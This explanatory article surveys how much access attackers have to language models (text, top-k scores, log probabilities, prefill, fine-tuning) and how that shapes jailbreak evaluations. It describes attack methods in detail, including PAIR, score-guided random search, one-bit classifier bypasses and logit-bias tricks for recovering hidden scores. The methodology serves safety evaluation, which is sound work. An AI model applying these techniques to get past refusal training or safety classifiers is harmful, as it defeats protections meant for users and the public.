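# Levels of Black-Box Access to Language Models and What They Mean for Attack Evaluations

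## What a caller can send to a language model and what comes back

A language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own servers, and everyone else uses those models through a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers. The company keeps the weights private. These are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model behaves. Someone who wants the model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold has to work without direct access to the weights. How far they get depends partly on their access level, which is what they can see of the model's output and what they can set in its input or training.

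When a tester reports in a safety evaluation that an attack failed, or that it worked nine times in ten, the result applies to an attacker with a particular level of access, and other attackers may have more or less. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* that research on attacks typically assumed either full access to the weights or a text-only channel, while real services often offered something in between. They attacked three features that OpenAI had added to its GPT-4 service (further training on the customer's data, calls to outside functions, and retrieval from documents) and found weaknesses in all three.

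Researchers use the common labels for levels of access, black box, grey box and white box, in conflicting ways. The terms feedback and control are plainer and more useful. Feedback is what the attacker sees after a query, which may be a refusal flag, text, or scores for individual tokens. Control is what the attacker can set beyond the user's message. In a single API call, the attacker exercises control in the request and gets feedback in the response.

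### From messages to one sequence of tokens

A caller sends a chat model a list of messages, each with a role. In OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, system messages contain the developer's instructions, which the model should follow whatever the user writes. User messages come from the end user, and assistant messages are the model's replies. Newer OpenAI models use a "developer" role instead of "system", and "tool" messages contain the results of programs the model has called.

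A language model takes a single sequence of tokens and continues it, with no separate slots for messages. This is true whether or not its developer trained it for chat, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software runs many open models. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can read or write. A few tokens mark structure instead of representing language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual ones, including markers for the start of a user's turn, the start of the assistant's turn, and the end of the sequence, which stops generation.

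A short piece of formatting code, the chat template, joins the messages in order, wraps each in its markers, and adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without this final marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The template printed in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also raises an error unless user and assistant messages alternate. According to Anthropic's notes on moving to its newer format, customers of its older API joined the messages themselves and sent one long string, in which the system prompt was the text before the first human turn.

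Templates differ between model families, which mark the same role with different tokens. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which moved identical text from one role to another, therefore had to record the exact markers for every model. Some families lack certain roles. Google's Gemma 2 has no system role, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) ran the attacks on Llama and Qwen models with a safety-minded system prompt and on Gemma without one. A gap in attack success between Gemma and the other two could come just as easily from the missing prompt as from the model.

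At this stage, the caller can control the system prompt, the conversation history and sometimes the start of the model's reply. A call to OpenAI's chat API carries the conversation so far, including assistant messages, and nothing in the format guarantees that the model wrote them. Anthropic has begun to check part of that history. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.1, launched in September 2026, comes with a check for changes to the text before a stored block of the model's reasoning. For accounts created since 31 August, the service rejects calls in which that text has changed. Callers control the start of the reply through prefill, which is text they write for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, explains how to use prefill to keep formatting tidy and role-play steady, but the company dropped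 the option with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### From scores to a reply

Given the sequence so far, the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that a user has asked what colour the sky is, and that the vocabulary has only four tokens (a real one has tens or hundreds of thousands).

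| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 5.0 | 148.41 | 0.696 | −0.362 |
| The | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.256 | −1.362 |
| It | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.035 | −3.362 |
| Usually | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.013 | −4.362 |

The third column adds up to 213.12, and dividing each entry by that total gives the probabilities. The log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It equals the logit minus the logarithm of the total, here 5.362, so any two log probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits. Someone who sees all the log probabilities therefore knows the logits except for one constant added to all of them. The log probability of a whole reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

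The service then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the answer, and the caller may never see it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request.

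Callers can sometimes change the draw. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists a temperature setting between 0 and 2, which divides the logits before softmax. At temperature 2, the probability of "Blue" in the example falls from 70 to 51 percent, while that of "Usually" rises from 1.3 to 6.9 percent. Top-p restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. With a share of 0.9, only "Blue" and "The" remain. The caller can also add a bias, from −100 to 100, to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding 2 to the logit of "It" would raise its probability from 3.5 to 21 percent.

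A caller may receive only the generated text, such as "Blue", or also its log probability, such as −0.362, and possibly the scores of other likely tokens. OpenAI returns at most 20 of these top-k scores at each position, up from 5 when it published *Using logprobs* (2023). The reply also includes the reason the model stopped and a token count that covers hidden reasoning tokens.

None of these options is available on every model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 supports temperature, top-p and log probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and the original GPT-5 models reject all three. Anthropic returns an error if a caller changes temperature or top-p from the default on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5. "API access" is therefore too vague a description of an attacker's access, which depends on the model, its settings and the date.

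### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

A model that has only had its first training, on a very large body of text, continues a dangerous request much as it continues any other text. Developers then train it further on conversations, which includes refusal training. They add examples in which the assistant declines harmful requests, and where people or other models compare pairs of replies, they reward the model for the one that declines. This changes the weights, and therefore the logits, so that after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal score well above tokens that begin an answer. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so an answer always keeps some probability, and rewording the request changes how much. An attacker who sees log probabilities can track these changes even while every reply is still a refusal, whereas one who sees only text learns only whether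 the model refused this time.

Many services add a safety classifier, a separate model that reads the request, the reply or both and returns a decision. Anthropic runs classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and again while the model is writing. When a classifier stops a call, the caller gets "refusal" as the stop reason, and another field can give a category such as cyber or bio. An attacker can therefore distinguish a block by the classifier from a refusal by the model. Anthropic does not charge for calls blocked before any output, so such probing costs little, but it does require 30-day retention of Fable 5 data. Customers can also have a blocked request rerun automatically on another model. An evaluator who leaves this option on may attribute the results of two models to one.

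A jailbreak is an input, or a combination of input and settings, that gets a safety-trained model to give the kind of reply its training was meant to prevent. The standard measure of a jailbreak method is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a reply that a judge counts as harmful. To measure it, the tester applies the attack to each request in a set, sends the results to the target model and passes the replies to the judge. The judge may be a person, a rule that matches stock refusal phrases, or another language model with written criteria.

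Two choices in this procedure can greatly change the reported success rate. One is the query budget, the number of calls the attack may make to the target. If each try at a request succeeds 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A paper could therefore accurately report either 5 or 64 percent for the same attack on the same model, depending on the budget.

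The measured success rate also depends on the judge. A rule that searches for refusal phrases will count a rambling, useless reply as a success. If 10 of 100 replies are harmful, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones, the measured rate is 19 percent, almost double the true rate. The error grows if the attacker uses the same judge to pick the best of many attempts, because the search then favours replies that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

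### Four positions

People meet these models from four main positions. The table gives what each can typically see and set.

| Position | Feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-app user | Text of the reply, or a notice of refusal | The user's message and little else |
| API developer | Text, stop reason and token counts; log probabilities on some models | System prompt and message history; sampling settings and prefill on some models |
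| Fine-tuning customer | The same as the API developer | The same, plus training data |
| Holder of open weights | Every logit, and every intermediate value inside the model | The raw token sequence, the sampling code and the weights |

Chat-app users often reach a model through a third-party product. The product's developer writes the system prompt and decides how much of the reply to show. The model's provider may still monitor individual users. For example, OpenAI lets developers send a stable identifier, preferably hashed, for each user, which helps it detect people who break its policies.

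An API developer has an account with the provider and writes the messages directly. Access varies most from model to model for this type of caller, and many published papers on attacks assume this access without listing the options the attacks relied on.

A fine-tuning customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. This changes the model's weights, which stay on the provider's servers. OpenAI is phasing out this kind of access. According to the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuning closed in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs, but the models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

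Users of open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma download the weights and run the model themselves. They can prefill the reply and, with Hugging Face's software, the separate field in which some models write their reasoning. They can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output. No provider counts their queries, closes their account or uses a classifier to block an attack. An attack that succeeds on a downloaded model has therefore overcome only the model's refusal training, unless the tester added a filter.

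## What researchers have meant by "black box"

Researchers took the term "black box" from earlier work on image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker changes the pixels slightly, so that a person still sees a cat but the classifier labels the picture a fire engine. An attacker with white-box access, which includes the weights, can calculate which pixel changes help most, while one with black-box access has to learn this by querying the classifier. How hard that is depends on what the classifier returns, and by 2018 researchers had begun to treat different kinds of feedback as separate problems.

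### Labels, top scores and full scores

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) defined black-box access as the ability to submit any image and see the probability of every class. They argued that real services often give attackers less, and defined three more restrictive settings. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees every probability but can make only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the service returns scores for only the k most likely classes, as Google's Cloud Vision service did. In the label-only setting, the service returns a ranked list of labels without scores. Brendel and colleagues (2018) had already defined the narrowest case, hard-label feedback, in which the attacker sees a single label.

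Each kind of feedback called for a different attack. An attacker who sees every probability can estimate the gradient. They make two versions of the image, one with a little random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, and compare the target class's probability in each. Averaging these comparisons over many noise patterns shows roughly which way to change the pixels.

With top-k scores, this method fails at the outset, because a picture of a cat gets no score for "fire engine" if that class is outside the top k. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of the target class and gradually blended in the original image, keeping the target class in the top k throughout. With labels alone, they replaced the missing score by adding random noise to an image many times and recording how often the target label remained. The more often it remains, the more robustly the image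 is classified as the target.

They tested all three attacks on a standard classifier, with the same limit on how much any pixel could change. For the two settings with restricted feedback, they used the hardest case, k = 1.

| Feedback | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class probability | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
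| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the scores were hidden, the attack needed more than 200 times as many queries, but it still worked on most images. Ilyas and colleagues cite one commercial image-checking service whose prices started at $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, the median attack would cost about $28 if the classifier returned every probability and about $6,500 if it returned only the label. An evaluator who stopped each label-only attack at 100,000 queries would have missed at least half of the successes and might have called the classifier robust.

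### What the survey of 164 attacks left empty

Five years later, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what each assumed about the attacker. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research.) They used four axes:

- whether the attacker can query the target and adapt before the final attempt;
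- whether the service returns a hard label, top-k scores or all scores;
- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data;
- whether the attacker has enough of that data to train a useful model.

The last two axes matter because many attackers develop their attack on a surrogate, a model they train or download to stand in for the target. If the attacker cannot query the target at all, this kind of transfer attack is almost the only option.

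The four axes produce a grid of 24 cells, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them.

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Hard label | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little to train on | Attacks | Attacks | One attack | Attacks |
| No overlap, enough to train on | None | None | None | None |
| Partial overlap, too little | Attacks | None | None | Attacks |
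| Partial overlap, enough | None | None | None | None |
| Full overlap, too little | Attacks | Attacks | None | Attacks |
| Full overlap, enough | Attacks | Attacks | None | Attacks |

Eight of the empty cells are for attackers with plenty of data that resembles the target's training data only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues thought this was perhaps the most realistic situation, since anyone can collect images from the internet but few people can obtain a company's private training set.

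The top-k column contains only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues. Suya and colleagues considered top-k scores the most likely feedback from a deployed classifier, but the second attack they designed for this setting mostly did worse than an existing hard-label attack. Researchers had therefore studied black-box attacks heavily while almost ignoring a form of access that companies commonly sold. A classifier that returned top-k scores and withstood the published attacks had been tested against very few that made proper use of those scores.

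The grid also has gaps. Ilyas and colleagues treated a ranked list of labels without scores as a separate setting, but it falls somewhere between the grid's hard-label and top-k columns. Suya and colleagues deliberately left out attackers who influence the target's training. They had no axis for control over other parts of the input, because the caller of an image classifier supplies little besides an image.

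### What changed with language models

A language model's reply gives an attacker much more information than a hard label does. It may show that the model misunderstood the request, answered half of it, or objected to one phrase. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attack called PAIR uses this information. One language model writes a prompt, the target replies, and another model scores the reply. The first model then revises the prompt based on the score. The attacker never sees a probability but still gets a score for every reply, whereas Ilyas and colleagues needed many queries to build one score from labels. The closest equivalent of a hard label is a safety classifier that reveals only whether it blocked a message.

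Token scores guide an attacker less directly than class scores do. An attacker who wants an image classifier to answer "fire engine" can see the probability of that label, which is the number they want to raise. A language model gives probabilities for the next token, so attackers who use them usually try to make the reply more likely to open with words of agreement. Wang and colleagues point out that the attack can fail even when this works, because the model may open as intended and then refuse or drift into irrelevant text.

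The caller of a language model may also set the system prompt, earlier messages, the sampling settings and the start of the reply. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing only the system prompt. They prepared attacks against seven open models in their default state, then reran the same attack texts under system prompts that gave the model a personality but were not designed to affect safety. With a "conscientious" personality, one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2 to 58 percent. Another attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54 to 2 percent under one of the personalities. The models were small, and larger ones may be steadier. Suya and colleagues' grid does not account for differences in system prompts.

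Image research also had an agreed way to limit the size of the attack, since a person would notice a large enough change to the pixels. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, note that text has no such built-in limit. Their attacks on models trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents generally succeeded more often as they raised the number of tokens the attacker could add from 20 to 35. They had white-box access, but someone who can only send queries also has to decide how long the added text may be. Two papers may therefore test attackers of different strength even if they assume identical feedback.

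### The same access under different labels

Wang and colleagues use "black-box" for their access to OpenAI's models, which includes the log probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position. This matches the older usage from image research, in which scores are part of the output and access stops being black-box only when the attacker obtains gradients. Park and colleagues call an attack that relies on log probabilities grey-box, because they regard the scores as partial internal signals. The two groups disagree about whether scores belong to the model's output or its internals, and a provider's decision about what to give customers doesn't settle this.

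*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a review of 272 studies, gives log probabilities as an example of grey-box access in its definitions. But its catalogue has only two main branches, black-box and white-box, and it lists attacks that use log probabilities in the black-box branch, with a note that the setting is grey-box. It puts malicious fine-tuning in the white-box branch. That label fits someone who has downloaded a model, but it fits a customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service poorly, because the customer supplies training data and never sees the weights.

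*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's entry point. (Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) The entry points are the application's input or the model's API, the data placed in the model's context, the model's activations, and its weights or training data. Entry points are more informative than labels such as "black-box" and "grey-box", but sorting real attacks by entry point still proved difficult. Under manual attacks through the application's input, the paper lists work by Pelrine and colleagues, whose attacks on GPT-4 included fine-tuning. Under black-box jailbreaks, it lists the attack that Park and colleagues call grey-box, and GCG, a method that uses gradients to choose the tokens it adds to a prompt.

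Classifying GCG as black-box makes sense if the label describes the access needed to use an attack, because an attacker can find a string with gradients on an open model and then paste it into a chat app that returns only text. GCG is white-box if the label describes the access needed to find the attack. One label can't cover both kinds of access, and authors seldom explain which one they mean.

Two papers from January 2026, which share two authors, apply the same vocabulary to the access that developers give outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, along with log probabilities and control over sampling. It classifies fine-tuning as white-box only when the evaluator can also choose the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes,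 but elsewhere it lists the ability to fine-tune as white-box without that condition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with training data, source code and company documents.

| Access | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Another category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Wang and colleagues; Verma and colleagues, judging by an attack they list | Park and colleagues; Hong and colleagues, in their definitions; Charnock and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues | | |
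| Fine-tuning on one's own data | | Charnock and colleagues, in their table | Hong and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues: outside the box; Verma and colleagues: training attack |
| The model's written reasoning | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | | |
| A version of the model without refusal training | Charnock and colleagues | | | Brundage and colleagues: outside the box |

Some of the conflict comes from a difference in purpose. Charnock and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, want to describe how much a company reveals to an evaluator. Providing a version of the model without refusal training is a major concession, even if the evaluator only exchanges text with it. But such a model lacks the obstacle that jailbreak researchers study. Charnock and colleagues' scheme is also odd when applied to attacks. It counts control over sampling as grey-box access, so a developer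 who changes the temperature through an ordinary API could already have more than black-box access.

A reader cannot tell from the phrase "robust to black-box attacks" whether the attacker saw token scores. "Grey-box" is even vaguer. In Charnock and colleagues' table, it covers both customers who see a few log probabilities and evaluators who can observe some of the model's neurons.

### A service with prefill and no scores

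Suppose that a service offers prefill but returns only text. Its feedback is the same as a chat app's, yet its callers can do something that chat-app users cannot. A formula from Wang and colleagues helps to show how much this may matter. They divide the openings of a reply into those that tend to lead to an answer (A) and those that tend to lead to a refusal (B). The probability that an attack succeeds is then

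Pr(success) = Pr(A) × Pr(success | A) + Pr(B) × Pr(success | B)

If a model opens with A 1 percent of the time, gives a harmful answer in half of those cases, and never does so after B, the attack succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. An attacker with log probabilities can search for a prompt that raises Pr(A), which may take many queries. An attacker with prefill can write an opening of type A without using log probabilities, which sets Pr(A) to 1. If that opening is typical of its type, the success rate rises to 50 percent. Prefill helps less against a model that tends to return to a refusal after agreeing, because its Pr(success | A) is lower.

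None of the schemes above lists prefill, so this service has to be classified by their general definitions. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, it would offer less than black-box access because it reveals no probabilities. It would fall in or near the hard-label column of Suya and colleagues' grid, along with a chat app. It would also fall short of Wang and colleagues' version of black-box access, although its callers can directly set what an attacker with scores has to search for. Hong and colleagues define black-box access as interaction through inputs and outputs only, and Brundage and colleagues define it similarly, so both would call the service black-box.

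Verma and colleagues come closer to capturing the difference because they distinguish access to the model's API from access to an application's input. Their scheme would separate this caller from a chat-app user, but not from an API customer without prefill. Charnock and colleagues' table can be read as classifying the caller's access as either black-box or grey-box. The caller only queries the model and examines its outputs, which is black-box access. But Charnock and colleagues count control over how the model selects tokens as grey-box, and writing the first tokens could be seen as an extreme form of that control.

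Under most of these definitions, a developer could thus test a model through a chat window, report that it resisted black-box attacks, and sell access with prefill as "black-box" too. A longer description of the access being sold, such as "text feedback, with control over the start of the reply", would show customers that the test had left out something an attacker could use.

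## What the attacker can see: text, top-k scores and full log probabilities

Many automated attacks on language models work by trial and error. A program starts with a prompt that the model refuses, changes it, sends the new version, and keeps the change if it seems to help. Judging whether it helped is often the hardest step, because the model may refuse both versions. The value of feedback to an attacker therefore depends on how well one query shows whether the change helped.

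The table defines four levels of feedback. The target token is the token the attacker wants the reply to begin with, such as a word of agreement.

| Feedback | What one query tells the attacker about the changed prompt |
|---|---|
| Hard label | Whether the filter or the model blocked this attempt |
| Text | Whether the model refused this time, and what it wrote, which the attacker can grade |
| Top-k scores | The log probability of the target token if it is among the k likeliest, otherwise only an upper limit |
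| Full log probabilities | The log probability of the target token, however unlikely it is |

### Refusals and graded replies

An attacker learns almost nothing from a bare refusal about which of two prompts is better. If the old prompt works 10 times in 10,000 tries and the new one 12 times, the model refuses the old prompt 99.90 percent of the time and the new one 99.88 percent. A refusal of the new prompt is almost equally likely whether or not the change helped, so it shifts the odds that it did by only about 0.02 percent. A success would be more informative, but the attacker can expect to make hundreds of queries before seeing one.

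Even so, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute defeated classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed, using one bit of feedback per query (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's and about 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts exempt from bans.

When the attacker can read the reply, a second language model can give it a rough score from 1 to 10. This judge might assign 1 to a flat refusal, 4 to a vague answer full of warnings, and 10 to a complete answer. A change that raises the score from 1 to 4 then counts as progress, even though neither reply is a successful jailbreak.

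PAIR, the attack in which one model revises its prompts based on the target's replies, relies on this kind of reading. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) also asked the attacking model to assess how each new prompt improved on the earlier ones. For each harmful request, they ran 30 separate conversations between the two models with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries.

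In the July 2024 revision of the paper, the judge answers only yes or no. A yes ends the search, so the only verdict the attacking model receives is "no", and it has to infer from the text of the replies whether it is getting closer. The revision reports these results on 100 harmful requests. The last column adds the queries spent on failures, assuming each failed search used all 90 queries.

| Target | Success rate | Average queries in successful searches | Queries per jailbreak, failures included |
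|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

The "twenty queries" in the title refers only to successful searches. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which requests will work also uses queries on failures, so each jailbreak against GPT-4 takes about five times as many queries. All of these targets date from 2023 or early 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models.

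The results also leave some doubt about how much the feedback helped. Chao and colleagues found that a conversation was most likely to produce a jailbreak on its first or second attempt, and the first attempt uses no feedback. Longer conversations brought diminishing returns, and the attacking model tended to get stuck in a loop after more than 50 rounds. Much of PAIR's success may therefore have come from starting 30 separate conversations. In a separate test on Vicuna, removing the instruction to assess improvement lowered the success rate only from 93 to 87 percent.

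The judge was another weak point. It missed 47 percent of the replies that a majority of three human experts had labelled as jailbreaks, so PAIR probably discarded some prompts that worked. Chao and colleagues chose this judge because it flagged only 7 percent of the replies that the experts considered harmless. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often overall but flagged 16 percent of those replies.

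### Estimating a probability from text

An attacker with text-only access could also send each prompt many times and count how often the reply begins with the target token. To tell two probabilities p₁ and p₂ apart, they need roughly this many samples of each prompt:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, so an attacker comparing two equally good prompts would wrongly see a difference 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For p₁ = 0.0010 and p₂ = 0.0012, the term in square brackets is 0.0022 and the squared difference is 0.00000004, so n is about 430,000. In that many tries, the target token would appear about 430 times with the old prompt and about 520 times with the new one.

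An attacker who sees noiseless log probabilities needs one query per prompt to tell which of two prompts is better. If the first prompt scores −6.908 and the second −6.725, the second is better because its log probability is higher.

The cost of sampling falls quickly as the target token becomes more likely or the improvement larger.

| Probability with the old prompt | Probability with the new prompt | Samples of each prompt |
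|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 430,000 |
| 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 23,500 |
| 0.010 | 0.012 | 43,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 3,800 |

Scores are therefore most valuable at the start of an attack on a model that almost always refuses. An attacker can tolerate more mistakes than this test allows, because a search can recover from a few of them. But an attacker who accepts a 20 percent chance of a false alarm and misses half of all real improvements still needs about 39,000 samples of each prompt in the first case. PAIR avoids this problem by making large changes to the wording and looking for one that works outright.

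Sampling also requires some randomness in the replies. At temperature zero, the service is meant to choose the most likely token every time, so the attacker sees no change in the reply's opening until the target token becomes the most likely one. The log probability would show any earlier changes in the target token's probability.

### Noise in the scores

Real services return slightly different scores for the same query. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used log probabilities to guide a random search, which changes part of the prompt at random and keeps the change if the target token becomes more likely. They sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times with the temperature set to zero and a fixed seed, which is supposed to make random choices repeatable, but the log probability of the first token still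 varied. This noise made the search less effective, although the search still succeeded on most requests.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, measured similar noise on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. They scored the same eight-token string after the same prompt 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068 in its total log probability. If independent readings have standard deviation σ and the true scores differ by d, the attacker needs about

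n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / d²

readings of each prompt. For the earlier example, d is 0.182. With σ = 0.068, n comes to 2.2, so three readings of each prompt would do the work of 430,000 text samples. The comparison is rough because the noise figure comes from a particular model and string, but it would take far more noise to close the gap.

Noise matters more when improvements are small. Detecting a rise from 0.00100 to 0.00101 would take about 730 readings of each prompt. A search that tries thousands of changes and keeps the highest scores will also keep some that scored well only because of noise, and the attacker would have to measure the changes again to identify them. In Hayase and colleagues' search, though, the best and worst prompts under consideration usually differed by at least 3 in log probability, more than 40 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the researchers relied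 on single readings.

The same variation affects the final test of an attack. When Hayase and colleagues reran their successful prompts once, 519, or about 90 percent, produced the target string again. An evaluation that counts an attack as successful after one success may therefore include attacks that fail on the next try.

### Tokens outside the top k

If the target token isn't among the top k, the attacker learns only that its probability is below some limit. Statisticians call this a censored observation.

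In the earlier example about the colour of the sky, the four tokens had probabilities of 0.696 ("Blue"), 0.256 ("The"), 0.035 ("It") and 0.013 ("Usually"). If the service returns only the top two, the attacker can work out that the probability of "Usually" is at most 0.048, the remainder after the top two. If a change to the prompt raised it from 0.013 to 0.020 and lowered "It" by the same amount, the service would return exactly the same scores.

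An attacker with top-k scores can't see the target token's score while the token is too unlikely to be in the top k. Scores would help most at this stage, but the attacker is no better off than one who sees only text. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not find this limit critical with k = 20, because they could often word a prompt so that the target token entered the top 20. They could then follow its exact score.

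Until March 2024, callers of OpenAI's API could get around censoring with the logit bias, the setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit. Let i be the hidden token and j a token that is visible both with and without the bias. Adding b to the logit of i changes all the probabilities, from p to p′, but any two log probabilities from one query still differ by the same amount as their logits:

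log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

log p′ᵢ − log p′ⱼ = zᵢ + b − zⱼ

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

log pᵢ = log pⱼ + (log p′ᵢ − log p′ⱼ) − b

The caller can see every term on the right. In the example, a bias of 5 makes "Usually" the most likely token, with a log probability of −0.420, while "Blue" falls to −1.420. Without the bias, "Blue" had a log probability of −0.362. The hidden score for "Usually" is therefore −0.362 + (−0.420 + 1.420) − 5 = −4.362, which matches the value in the first table of this reference.

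In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to recover the scores of whole vocabularies. With top-5 scores, each query could return the scores of one reference token and four tokens whose scores would otherwise be hidden, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took about 25,000 queries per prompt. Recovering a single token's score took only one biased query and one unbiased query.

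OpenAI closed this route in March 2024. According to Hayase and colleagues, a logit bias no longer affects which tokens appear in the list of top scores. Carlini and colleagues report that Google also changed its API in response to their work.

A slower method still worked, at least for a time. If a caller can bias tokens and the service always outputs the most likely one, the caller can raise the bias on a token whose probability is hidden until that token appears in the text. The bias needed equals the gap between its logit and the logit of the token that appeared before. For "Usually" and "Blue", this gap is 4. Repeating this for every token gives all the logits except for a shared constant, and softmax then gives all the probabilities. Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries several such methods need.

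| Feedback available along with a logit bias | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 log probabilities | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| Log probability of the top token only | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| Text only, best method | 3.7 | 18 bits |

For the middle row, they assumed that the caller could only lower a token's logit by 1 or leave it alone. The last row shows that an attacker can still recover hidden scores if the service offers enough control over the input. Text feedback with a logit bias gave accurate scores but took about 15 times as many queries. Hayase and colleagues noted that this kind of method still worked on OpenAI's models in May 2024, although it would have made their attack much more expensive.

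### Attacks that use the scores

Hayase and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct while the logit-bias method still worked. They set a stricter goal than most jailbreak studies, requiring the model to produce one exact harmful string, chosen from a set of 574, rather than any harmful reply. Their program repeatedly changed the prompt, used a small open model to screen out unpromising changes, and queried OpenAI's model for the total log probability of the target string after each remaining prompt.

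Scoring a whole string is harder than scoring its first token. The service returns scores for the tokens it generates, so the attacker can't easily get scores for a string the model is unlikely to write. Until about September 2023, callers could avoid this problem by putting the string in the prompt and asking OpenAI to score the prompt. After OpenAI removed that option, Hayase and colleagues added the string to the prompt one token at a time and recovered the score of the next token at each step. This worked because the model continued whatever text it received. On a chat model, the attacker would need prefill to do the same.

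The attack produced the exact string for 79.6 percent of strings at a cost of at most 10 cents each, and for 86.0 percent at a cost of at most 20 cents. All 574 attempts together cost $80. But a carefully chosen starting prompt had already worked on 28 percent of the strings before the search began. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the attack on 20 strings from random starting prompts, it succeeded on only two. An attacker can use scores to tell which small change is better, but a series of such changes may still not produce a working attack within the budget.

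A test on open models shows more directly what the scores contributed. Hayase and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as the surrogate and the smaller Vicuna-7B as the target. A pure transfer attack, with no feedback from the target, produced none of the strings. An attack that used the same surrogate but chose between candidate prompts according to the target's own scores produced 38.8 percent of them. This attack could make nearly 400 times as many queries as the one on OpenAI's model, so its result applies to an attacker with a large query budget.

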